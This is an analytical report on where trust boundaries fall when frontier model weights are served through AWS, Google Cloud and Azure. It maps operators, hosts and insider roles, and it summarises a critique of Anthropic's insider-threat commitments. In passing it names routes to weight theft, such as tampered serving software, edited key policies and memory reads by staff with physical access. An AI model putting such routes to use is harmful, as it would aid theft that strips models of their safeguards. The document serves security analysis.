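# Where trust boundaries fall when frontier models are served through third-party clouds

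## Weights, cloud servers and what a trust boundary is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers set by training. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually sells the model's answers but keeps the weights secret. Serving millions of people takes many servers, which often belong to another company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, called the host. Once the weights are on the host's machines, people who do not work for the developer may be able to copy them. A trust boundary is the line between the parties that must behave well for the weights to stay secret and everyone else.

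### What a stolen copy is worth

Weights are "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files", as OpenAI put it in a post that The Decoder reported. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of a frontier model's files in the terabytes. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of which calculation follows which. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

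Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited an estimate of under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024, for models that others have long since overtaken.

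Someone who runs stolen weights on outside machines also escapes the developer's safeguards, because they bypass the service ordinary customers use, which can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) makes this danger central to its case for guarding the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind the model.

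The owner of a model cannot revoke a stolen copy of its weights. A company can change a leaked password so that the stolen one stops working, but copied weights give the same answers as the original for as long as the thief keeps the file, and the thief can copy it again. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Once a model's weights are public, guarding any particular copy has no value.

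The size of the weights is the defender's one natural advantage, since terabytes take time to move and the traffic is hard to hide. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that its security staff would notice a theft before it finished. A limit on network traffic protects much less against someone who can reach the machine itself.

### Why the weights have to be readable

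Encryption protects a file stored on a disk or sent across a network, but it is much harder to protect a file that a computer is using. To answer a prompt, the server turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and this arithmetic needs the weights' true values. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed required.

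The server needs a readable copy of the weights while the model is answering, and it keeps that copy in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the multiplying. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the server copies the weights from its main memory into accelerator memory when the service starts and leaves them there, unchanged, until the service stops. One loaded copy may answer millions of requests. The paper also reports that the weights are unencrypted in that memory even on chips with confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to keep the host's own software from reading data in use.

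Keeping the weights on disconnected machines would solve the problem, but it would also end the developer's business because customers expect answers at any hour.

### Why they sit on someone else's machines

Developers use outside clouds mainly for computing capacity. Jain and colleagues write that developers train models in a few tightly managed clusters but answer requests on accelerators rented across many data centres, with a stable copy of the weights in each. OpenAI similarly described its deal with the chip company Cerebras as outside capacity that it would add to its own systems in phases.

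Sales are another reason. Many large buyers already have a contract and a completed security review with one of the big cloud providers, and find it easier to add a model to that account than to take on a new supplier. Investment ties also favor this arrangement, since Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI.

For these reasons, more places hold a copy of the weights. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 dates Anthropic's partnerships with all three big clouds to November 2025. The writer also observes that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

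### Up the stack of a cloud server

A cloud server is built in layers. Whoever controls a lower layer can generally access the layers above it, unless special hardware prevents that.

The lowest layer is the building, and whoever controls it decides who has physical access to the machines. If the developer encrypted the weights, someone who steals a disk also needs the key to read them. The weights are more exposed while the machine is running. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that without hardware protection the weights are unencrypted in the server's main memory and on the links between its chips, where someone with physical access can read them.

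The next layer is firmware, the small programs inside the chips and circuit boards that start the machine before any other software runs. Anyone who can replace it can weaken every protection that starts later, including attestation, the signed measurement that lets an outsider check which software a machine has started.

The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. It has to manage their memory, so in a conventional server it can also read that memory. The developer Cohere tells customers in *Security Model* that, without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". An engineer who can change the hypervisor could therefore add a function that copies out the weights, and the developer's software would detect nothing unusual.

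The virtual machine has an operating system with its own administrators, and anyone with full rights on it can read the weights after the machine has decrypted them. Either the developer or the host may run the virtual machine, and either may run the serving software, the program that loads the weights, takes in prompts and sends back answers. This program must handle the weights in readable form, so a person who can alter its code can make it write them somewhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if the host alone builds the program, the developer cannot rule out that the host has added a way to extract the weights, even after reading the source code, because the finished program may differ from that code.

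Two more layers, the key management service and the administrator accounts, sit beside the others. The key management service stores encryption keys and decides which machines or people may use them. A thief therefore doesn't need to know a key, only to be on the list of those for whom the service will decrypt. Administrator accounts let people start, duplicate and reconfigure machines and rewrite security rules. Engineers call this set of controls the control plane, and they call the part where the machines do their work the data plane. An administrator who never logs in to a server holding the weights might still be able to copy them by changing a rule in the key service.

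### The weight boundary and its two tests

The weight boundary is the set of people, software and key systems that could obtain a readable copy of the weights, or change the controls that prevent it. The definition has two halves, and each gives a test to put to any party:

1. Could this party read the weights?
2. Could it change the control that stops it from reading them?

A party is inside the trust boundary if it can decrypt the weights or change who can. People tend to check only the first condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic show why that isn't enough with the example of a key policy that correctly refuses everyone except the approved serving machine. Anyone who can edit the policy can add their own name, so for practical purposes they can decrypt the weights.

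The second test can also put a host inside the trust boundary while leaving its individual employees outside. In 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said that by design its Nitro servers have "no mechanism for any Amazon employee to access" a customer's virtual machine (quoted in AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts*). If that is entirely true, the first test gives a no for every Amazon engineer's login. Amazon writes the Nitro software, though, and could release a version with such a mechanism. A single engineer probably could not do that alone if colleagues have to review the change. The company could, by its own choice or under a government's order, and so could an attacker who took over its release process.

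That is a judgement about ability, not about Amazon's intentions. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) makes a similar admission from the developer's side. The company wrote that it would, for the time being, rely on its computing providers for security in the physical data centre and the hypervisor, because the means of sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established.

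Take a made-up deployment. A developer rents virtual machines, stores the weights encrypted, and keeps the key in the host's key management service. The hypervisor gives the host's staff no way to log in, and the machines have no confidential computing. The tests then come out roughly like this:

| Party | Could it read the weights? | Could it change what stops it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a copy of the encrypted file | No | No |
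| Developer's engineer with full rights on the serving machine | Yes | No need |
| Developer's cloud administrator who can edit the key policy but has no login to that machine | No | Yes, by editing the policy |
| Technician in the host's data centre | Possibly, with equipment on the running machine | No need, if so |
| One engineer on the host's hypervisor team | No | Only if one person can release a new version |
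| The host as a company | Possibly, through its technicians | Yes: it writes the hypervisor and runs the key service |

Half of the parties in the table work for the developer or have no connection to either company. Moving the weights to the developer's own building would remove the parties in the last three rows, but the administrator who controls the key policy would have the same access as before.

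### Prompts and weights need separate promises

Customers want the host to keep their prompts and the model's answers private, while developers want it to keep the weights private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims that call for separate designs, and a system may achieve only one of them. In one arrangement they describe, the host decrypts the customer's prompt and passes it into a sealed environment that holds the weights, so the host can read the prompt but not the weights. A host could also protect prompts but not weights, if it never stored prompts or showed them to the developer but had its own staff run the program that holds the weights.

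In the design Anthropic sketched, a prompt has to be readable on both the server that receives the request and the server that runs the model. Weights have to be readable only on the server that runs the model, but they stay loaded for as long as the service runs, while the prompt changes with each request.

Most published promises address customers' concerns. Cohere's page is about who could access "your data", meaning the buyer's. AWS's 2024 statement mentions weights, but as an example of customer content. A developer that rents machines from AWS and runs its own service on them is the customer, so the promise covers its weights. If the cloud company instead runs the service with weights the developer supplied, the customers are the people who send prompts, and a promise to them gives the developer little assurance about its weights.

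These interests can conflict, because moving the model closer to the customer's data also moves the weights further from the developer. The chip maker NVIDIA describes most current use as a compromise, in which the leading developers protect their models by serving them through cloud interfaces, although business customers would rather process data in environments they control.

In a statement about model weights, Anthropic has written that third-party partners must apply controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. This is Anthropic's requirement; confirmation from the host, or from an auditor who had checked, would be better evidence that the controls are in place.

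### The order of work

To draw the weight boundary for a real deployment, take the questions in this order:

1. Who runs the serving software, the developer's staff or the host's?
2. How many people on each side could reach the weights? Developers and critics disagree about whether the host's staff count as the developer's insiders.
3. What do the hypervisor and the hardware shut out, and who has checked?
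4. Who controls the keys, and who can edit the rules for using them?
5. What do the contract and the law give the developer if the host breaks its word?
6. Who monitors use of the model, installs updates and can withdraw it?

Some answers are better supported than others, so each needs a note of whether a company has documented it, only asserted it, or left it unknown. Readers can then compare the same model across different hosts.

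## Finding out who runs each service

The trust boundary around the model weights depends mostly on which company operates the serving software and which owns the machines it runs on. In practice, there are three arrangements.

When a developer runs its own software in its own data centres, no cloud company handles the weights, and only the developer's staff and the contractors it admits can reach them. Anthropic plans to do this but has not yet done so. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the plan appears in the company's S-1, the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public.

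A developer can run its own software on machines rented from a cloud provider. The developer's engineers load the weights, hold the logins to the virtual machines and update the code. The provider's engineers still control the building, the firmware and the hypervisor, so anyone drawing the trust boundary has to work out how much access that gives them to the developer's software and weights.

In a cloud-run service, the developer delivers the weights to the cloud company, whose engineers operate the program that loads them. The host no longer has to reach the weights through the underlying infrastructure, because its own software must read them to answer a prompt. The host company is therefore inside the weight boundary by design, however few of its employees can log in. The developer stays inside too, since it keeps the original files and the staff who look after them, so delivering the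 weights only adds people to the boundary.

Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the prospectus cited in KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

### The sentence to look for

Sales pages are a poor guide to who runs a service. They are written for buyers, who want to know which account to use and who will bill them, and phrases like "available in" or "runs in your environment" fit cloud-run and developer-run services equally well. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic wrote that Claude "runs in your Azure environment" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud) and that "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor" (inference is running a trained model to produce answers). Only the second statement identifies who runs the software.

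The sentence identifying who operates a service is usually short and found in the developer's technical documentation. A reader can search the page for "operates" and "managed", note which company operates the service, and then look separately for where inference runs. The two answers are often in different paragraphs and often name different companies. It also helps to record who made the statement and when, because nobody outside the company may have checked its description of its own service, and these pages change every few weeks.

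### Amazon sells Claude in two ways

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers call models from many developers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes a service on AWS-managed infrastructure where Anthropic personnel have no access to the machines that do the inference. Anthropic calls this "zero operator access", although the people it excludes there are its own staff and not those of AWS, which both operates and hosts this cloud-run service.

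Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, despite its name, whereas AWS operates Bedrock. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* lists both operators in a comparison table, in a row headed "Who operates the stack". AWS provides the sign-in system, access rules and billing for Claude Platform on AWS. A notice at sign-up explains that Anthropic processes prompts and answers outside AWS.

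The documentation doesn't make clear who owns the machines behind Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic warns that inference "may route to Anthropic's primary cloud", without naming that cloud, and that parts of the service may move without notice. Customers can pin their requests to a geography, but that setting doesn't determine which company hosts them. "Outside of AWS" probably describes the edge of AWS's own service and responsibilities. It doesn't prove that another company owns the machines, since Amazon also rents Anthropic a great deal of capacity. The host may change between Amazon and another company from one request to the next.

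Anthropic says that Claude Platform on AWS uses a separate pool of capacity from Bedrock and Anthropic's own API. If the pools are separate machines, and not just separate usage limits, a model sold through all three services exists in readable form on at least three sets of accelerators.

Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which customers' programs send requests. Anthropic's statement that its staff have no access appears on the page for the newer one, bedrock-mantle. By late November 2026, that endpoint carried most of the current Claude models, but Bedrock serves Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only on the older one, bedrock-runtime. Anthropic's June table lists AWS as the operator there too, so the arrangement is almost certainly the same. However, the no-access statement comes from a page about an endpoint that doesn't carry either model.

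### One Microsoft product, two hosts

AWS runs Claude in Bedrock, but Microsoft does not run Claude in Foundry, Azure's counterpart to Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, and Anthropic operates the service in both, though customers use Azure accounts, billing and network controls. Microsoft announced general availability on 29 June 2026, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported.

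Anthropic operates the service under both options. "Hosted on Azure" runs on Azure infrastructure, so in this report's vocabulary it is developer-run on rented machines, with Microsoft as the host. "Hosted on Anthropic" runs on "Anthropic infrastructure", which may itself be rented, so its host is unidentified.

The options also carry different models. Anthropic's summary gives Azure "some Opus, Sonnet, and Haiku models" and gives the Anthropic-hosted option every Claude model available in Foundry. The full list, as it stood in late November 2026, divides like this:

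| Claude family | Available with either option | Anthropic-hosted only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 5.5, 5, 4.8 | 4.7, 4.6, 4.5 |
| Sonnet | 5.5, 5 | 4.6, 4.5 |
| Haiku | 5.5, 4.5 | None |
| Fable | None | 5.2, 5.1, 5 |
| Mythos (limited access) | None | 5.2, 5.1, 5 |

Foundry runs seven of the 18 models on Microsoft's machines, and none of those is a Fable or a Mythos. Anthropic doesn't explain the division, and there is little evidence that it reflects a security judgement about Azure. Several older Opus and Sonnet models are missing from Azure too, perhaps because they predate the option. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out later, so they must be missing for some other reason, which could be capacity, security or contract terms.

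By contrast, the other two clouds, Amazon and Google, offer Fable and Mythos models through services they operate themselves, so their own serving software handles the weights of Anthropic's most capable models.

An auditor can identify the host of an existing Foundry deployment from the model version recorded in its settings, but not from its address, because both hosts use the same address format. The customer chooses the host from a menu labelled "Model version" when creating the deployment, and the default is Azure wherever the model is available there. Changing hosts requires a new deployment and a new deployment name in the program's requests, but the address and login method stay the same if the new deployment is in the same Foundry resource.

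### Google's service has a new name

People still call Google's version "Claude on Vertex AI", which was its name in June 2026, when Anthropic's guide to it was *Claude on Vertex AI*. By September, Anthropic was calling the underlying platform Agent Platform, short for Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Anthropic's current guide is *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The old name remains in the code, where customers import a component called AnthropicVertex.

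The words in brackets are there because Google Cloud now has two Claude offerings. Google operates the Google-managed one as part of Agent Platform, and Google Cloud describes it as a managed API with no infrastructure for customers to look after. It is a cloud-run service like Bedrock.

*Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), by Google Cloud's vice president of product management for Gemini, announced the general availability of an Anthropic-managed alternative on 23 October. Customers sign in and pay through Google, as they would through AWS for Claude Platform on AWS, but the location of inference is clearer here. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, inference for the Anthropic-managed version runs on Google Cloud, so the developer runs the service on machines rented from Google.

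Google uses the phrase "in-boundary" only for the Google-managed version, and the boundary it means is the one around customers' data. Both versions run on Google's machines, so the Anthropic-managed version doesn't keep the model weights away from Google, though the phrase could suggest otherwise. The two versions differ in whose engineers operate the software on those machines.

A year-old article about "Claude on Vertex" may accurately describe the Google-managed service, but it doesn't show which version a company uses today. Neither does an internal document that refers only to "Claude on Google Cloud."

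### Clues when nobody names the operator

Some services have no sentence with "operates" in it, and then indirect clues have to do. They vary a lot in quality.

Which company sets the request limits is weak evidence of who runs a service. AWS sets them for Claude in Bedrock and Google sets them for its managed version, and each company does run that service. But Foundry customers who want a higher limit request it from Microsoft, through the Azure portal, even though Anthropic runs the service. In Bedrock, AWS can grant a customer up to five million input tokens a minute by itself, but Anthropic has to approve anything higher.

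A missing feature is even weaker evidence that the cloud provider runs a service, because limits of the hosting environment can produce the same gap. Code execution, a tool that lets the model run programs while it works on an answer, is unavailable in Claude in Bedrock and in Google's managed version, and Anthropic attributes Bedrock's feature schedule to AWS. But it is also missing from Foundry's Azure-hosted option, which Anthropic operates.

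Retirement dates are a better indicator of who runs a service. In every Claude service where it is documented who sets these dates, the operator sets them. Google decides when the Claude models in its managed service retire, and Anthropic warns that partners set the dates on what it calls "partner-operated platforms". Foundry follows the schedule of Anthropic's own API. This pattern makes sense because whoever operates the software has to keep an old model loaded or take it down.

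A buyer can also ask the provider which company's employees can deploy a new version of the serving software. The answer is just a company name, so a provider's inability to give it in writing is also informative.

### OpenAI's models on other companies' clouds

OpenAI's arrangements are less well documented than Anthropic's and have changed recently. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models expired in April 2026, and OpenAI then began selling them through AWS and later Google Cloud, as KSL reported in October.

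The obvious guess is that Microsoft both hosts and operates OpenAI's models on Azure, since it has a licence to them and has sold them for years. The closest documentation is a copy of a Microsoft data-privacy page on another organisation's site. It contrasts Claude in Foundry, whose data Anthropic processes, with "models sold directly by Azure". If that group includes OpenAI's models, Microsoft processes their data and very probably runs the software. But the contrast doesn't mention OpenAI and covers who processes data, not who runs the software, so it supports the guess only indirectly.

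The Bedrock case rests on a similar guess. AWS operates Bedrock for Claude, so it would be odd if OpenAI's staff operated it for OpenAI's models. But AWS could divide the work the way Microsoft does on Foundry, where Microsoft sells some models itself and leaves others to their developers to run. The cell in the table stays empty until AWS or OpenAI states in writing who operates the service.

Google's offering is the newest, and press accounts of it are more specific. Google announced it on 21 October 2026 as a private preview, a trial for selected customers, with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026), the models will run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) adds that Google Cloud processes the model requests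 when developers connect OpenAI's coding tools to the platform. Google is therefore the host and probably the operator.

However, "processes the requests" could describe a Google front end with OpenAI's software behind it. Google describes a front end of that kind for the Anthropic-managed Claude service, where customers sign in with Google and Google sends the invoice. Google plans to add "Confidential Compute protections" to the OpenAI offering later, but does not specify in that plan whether they would protect prompts, weights or both.

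If Google does operate the service, OpenAI has given a direct competitor readable weights for its flagship model. Anthropic has done the same, since Google runs its models alongside Gemini.

### Developer-run seldom means developer-owned

A customer who goes straight to the developer's own API avoids only part of this, because the cloud company no longer operates the service but still hosts it.

The best public evidence comes from privacy documents. A company that handles personal data for its customers has to disclose its subprocessors, the other companies it uses to handle that data. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists three cloud infrastructure providers that receive data across all Anthropic products worldwide: AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Those products include the API that Anthropic sells under its own name, so even a service Anthropic runs itself may use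 machines that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An ordinary customer cannot see whose machines processed a given prompt.

A Microsoft customer who chooses "Hosted on Anthropic" in Foundry to keep a workload off Microsoft's machines has no written assurance that it will stay off them, because Azure is on the list for every Anthropic product. The Fable and Mythos models are absent from Foundry's Azure column, but that alone doesn't show that Microsoft's machines never hold their weights.

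Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic also has agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029, for computing on NVIDIA chips with SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. It expects all of the SpaceXAI capacity to arrive in December 2026, after which it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month.

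SpaceXAI is a rival developer. Anthropic's plans for those machines aren't public, but the weight boundary is the same for serving and training, since both put the model's weights in the machine's memory. Frontier weights would therefore be on SpaceXAI's hardware unless Anthropic used it only for small experimental models or for work that involves no model.

An outsider also can't assume that the serving machines are separate from the rest. Anthropic's prospectus describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and only $2.38 billion of that, about 27%, went to serving customers. The rest paid for training, research, free access and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and most of that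 work needs weights too. A trust boundary drawn only around the paid service would leave out machines that account for most of the spending.

Leases also make "owner" ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company that leases equipment usually controls it during the lease, so Anthropic may be the host for those machines even though another company owns the chips and perhaps a third owns the building. That can change a row in the table from "host" to "landlord", though the landlord's technicians can still enter the room.

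Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments differ, probably because each writer counts different contracts. Forlini's headline figure is up to $567 billion, while thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Tom's Hardware both give roughly $800 billion. On either figure, Anthropic will be renting infrastructure for years, whatever it builds for itself.

For the other large developers the public picture has more holes:

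- OpenAI rents at least part of its capacity. Besides the Cerebras deal, KSL reports one struck in 2025 under which Google Cloud supplies it with more. Who owns each building is a gap.
- Google develops Gemini and sells cloud computing, so for its own models the developer and the host are presumably one company. Whether it rents some of the buildings is a gap.
- SpaceXAI has enough machines to rent some to Anthropic. That shows control of the machines. Ownership of the buildings is a gap.
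- For Meta, both the machines and the buildings are gaps.

### "Data processor" doesn't mean "holder of the weights"

Documentation about data is much better than documentation about weights, so people use the first to answer questions about the second. The usual mistake starts with the term "data processor", which in European privacy law means a company that handles personal data on behalf of another company. In these documents, it shows who handles the prompts and answers and whose terms apply to them, but not whose machines have the model loaded.

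Foundry's Azure-hosted option shows most clearly that the data processor may not be the only company holding the weights. Anthropic is the data processor there, but the weights of seven Claude models are in the memory of Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft is inside the trust boundary for anyone worried about weight theft. InfoQ (2026) noted that Microsoft's own documentation calls Anthropic the "independent data processor" even for deployments on Azure. That is the important fact for a bank worried about its documents. InfoQ quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, won't allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data.

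On Bedrock, AWS is the only data processor, and Anthropic's staff can't reach the inference machines. But Anthropic is still a company to worry about, because it trained the model and has its own copy. An Anthropic engineer who can read the original files can get the model without an AWS login.

Lists of subprocessors also can't establish which companies hold a model's weights. Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, in a version from July 2024, defines its entries as third parties that help process personal data. That version lists Cloudflare, which routes and filters internet traffic, under "cloud infrastructure" alongside Google Cloud. ConductAtlas's summary of the current list includes Stripe for payments and Persona and Yoti for identity checks. Cloudflare, Stripe, Persona and Yoti have no evident reason to hold a model. A company that supplies machines only for training, with no customers'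 personal data on them, wouldn't belong on such a list but could still store the complete weights.

In every Claude service for which both facts are public, the data processor and the operator are the same company. If a document names only the processor, that company is a fair first guess at who runs the software, but its name doesn't help identify the host.

Details about data handling also change faster than the division of roles between the companies. In July, InfoQ read Microsoft's documentation to mean that content flagged by the safety systems could leave Azure for Anthropic to review. By November, Anthropic said flagged content was stored on Azure, and only operational records, such as safety scores and billing data, were kept on its own systems elsewhere. In both months, Anthropic operated the software and Microsoft owned the machines.

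### The services side by side

"Gap" in the table means that no public statement on that point is clear enough to rely on, even where a guess would be easy. The entries cover June to November 2026.

| Service | Operator | Host | Data processor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Gap for any one request; AWS, Google and Microsoft all supply infrastructure | Anthropic, for business customers | ConductAtlas; Anthropic's subprocessor list |
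| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | Anthropic's Bedrock guide; Anthropic's comparison of its AWS services |
| Bedrock's older endpoint, the only one there with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | AWS | AWS, by inference | AWS | Anthropic's comparison, June 2026 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Gap; requests may go to an unnamed "primary cloud" | Anthropic | Anthropic's comparison, June 2026 |
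| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic's Foundry guide; Anthropic's announcement |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Gap; "Anthropic infrastructure" may be rented | Anthropic | Anthropic's Foundry guide; copy of a Microsoft privacy page |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed), formerly Claude on Vertex AI | Google | Google | Google | Anthropic's guide; Anthropic's product page |
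| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google | Gap in the primary pages; Anthropic, according to an AI-written news item | Anthropic's product page; 金融界 |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Gap; Microsoft likely | Gap; Microsoft likely | Gap | None that names OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Gap; AWS likely | Gap; AWS likely | Gap | KSL, for the change in April 2026 only |
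| OpenAI models on Google Cloud (private preview) | Gap; Google likely | Google, according to press reports | Gap | Help Net Security; StartupCafe |
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI, presumably | Gap; some capacity is rented | Gap | KSL, for Google's supply of capacity |
| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's own services | The developer, presumably | Gap | Gap | None |

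## Counting the people who could reach the weights

A company's name is too coarse to define a weight boundary. "Google hosts it" might mean that a dozen people could reach the weights, or several thousand. People mostly get their access with their job, so they can be counted by role within each company. The two tests for each role are whether someone in it could read the weights and whether they could change whatever stops them.

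### Seven roles

- Building technicians move racks, swap cables and keep the power and cooling running. Few of them have a login to the servers, so most would have to attach equipment to a running machine.
- Hardware repair staff open the machines and take parts away. They may work for the host, or for the company that made the server or the chips. Encryption should protect the weights on any disk they remove.
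- Host administrators control accounts, networks, virtual machines and access rules from a distance.
- Authors and signers of host software produce the firmware and the hypervisor, and in a cloud-run service also the program that loads the weights. A signer adds the company's cryptographic signature to a finished version, and properly configured machines won't run a version without one.
- Support contractors fix faults that customers or engineers report. They may work for a third company, sometimes in another country, with access that lasts as long as the job.
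- Executives usually have no access of their own. They can give orders to people who do, or relax the review that would have caught a theft.
- The developer's own staff handle the original files, wherever the service runs. The developer's contractors may too.

With the roles in hand, the count goes like this:

1. Write down every place that holds the weights or controls them: serving machines, storage, training clusters, the key management service, and the system that builds the serving software.
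2. For each place, go through the seven roles and write down the employer. Two companies can fill the same role.
3. Count three groups separately: people with standing access, people who can request access, and people who would have to break a rule or give an order to get it.
4. Note how many people would have to act together.
5. Count accounts as well as people, including the accounts that programs use, because a thief with a stolen login has whatever access the owner had.
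6. Mark each figure as documented, asserted or unknown.

The third and fourth steps matter most, because a single control can change one number without changing another. Anthropic requires any employee who needs the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. That cuts the number of employees with standing access, perhaps to nearly none, but doesn't change the number who can ask for it.

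An outsider will have to enter "unknown" in most places. A developer negotiating with a host can ask for the figures. Those for the second and third groups are the most important to request, because a host can truthfully report that almost nobody has standing access while hundreds of people could get it by filing a ticket.

### What each arrangement adds and removes

| Role | Developer's own data centre | Developer-run on rented machines | Cloud-run |
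|---|---|---|---|
| Building technicians | Developer's, or a landlord's | Host's, or its landlord's | Host's, or its landlord's |
| Hardware repair staff | Developer's and the manufacturers' | Host's and the manufacturers' | Host's and the manufacturers' |
| Administrators of the machines | Developer's | Host's below the virtual machine, developer's inside it | Host's |
| Authors and signers of firmware and hypervisor | Developer's and its suppliers' | Host's and its suppliers' | Host's and its suppliers' |
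| Authors and operators of the serving software | Developer's | Developer's | Host's, perhaps with code from the developer |
| Support contractors | Developer's | Both companies' | Host's |
| Executives | Developer's | Both companies' | Both companies' |
| Keepers of the original files | Developer's | Developer's | Developer's |

The last row never changes, so moving to a cloud-run service adds the host's people to the count and removes almost no one. Even a developer that owns its building lets in repair staff from the chip maker. Some hosts say they have built servers that no employee can log in to. If so, much of the administrators' row no longer applies to the host.

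The table covers one service, but a model is usually available through several. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, as available on Bedrock, Vertex, Azure and its own direct service. The count for Opus 4.6 therefore includes everyone who could reach the weights through any of the four. A bank that picks the most careful of them may improve the privacy of its prompts, but its choice doesn't reduce the number of people who could reach the weights.

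### What Anthropic promised about insiders

Whether the host's people count as the developer's insiders determines which thieves the developer has promised to stop. In November 2025, the meaning of "insider" caused a public argument over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document in which the company ties safeguards to what its models can do.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 14 May 2025, was then in force. It set out an ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which applied, among other cases, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups,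 terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

It also named attackers it did not aim to stop: state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, and roughly ten non-state actors with state-level resources that could develop new attacks from zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic distinguished two kinds of insider risk. "Basic insider risk" came from insiders who lack "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", and Anthropic promised robust controls against it. "Sophisticated insider risk" came from insiders who have "persistent access" to those systems or "can request time-limited access". This second kind was out of scope, as were insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic did not define "insider".

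The terms "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider" are a little misleading, because this definition classifies people only by their access, not their skill. A brilliant programmer in the sales department is a basic insider, and a careless engineer with a weekly shift on the serving machines is a sophisticated one.

The exclusion was new. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), the earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the company described the change as a minor revision. Anthropic made the change in the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

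The standard's "Third-party environments" clause also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet all these criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic's published response was its requirement that partners apply equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections.

### The case against Anthropic

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, posted his argument there on the day Anthropic announced that Claude was coming to Microsoft's cloud. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned in five steps:

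1. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude was on sale in many cloud regions, so its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team "virtually unlimited physical access" to a machine holding the weights, for instance by having someone alter access logs, or by redirecting traffic so that a new server started up somewhere else.
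4. A competent team with that access could read the weights out of the machine, since the protections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic had recommended against this were mostly not standard practice.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

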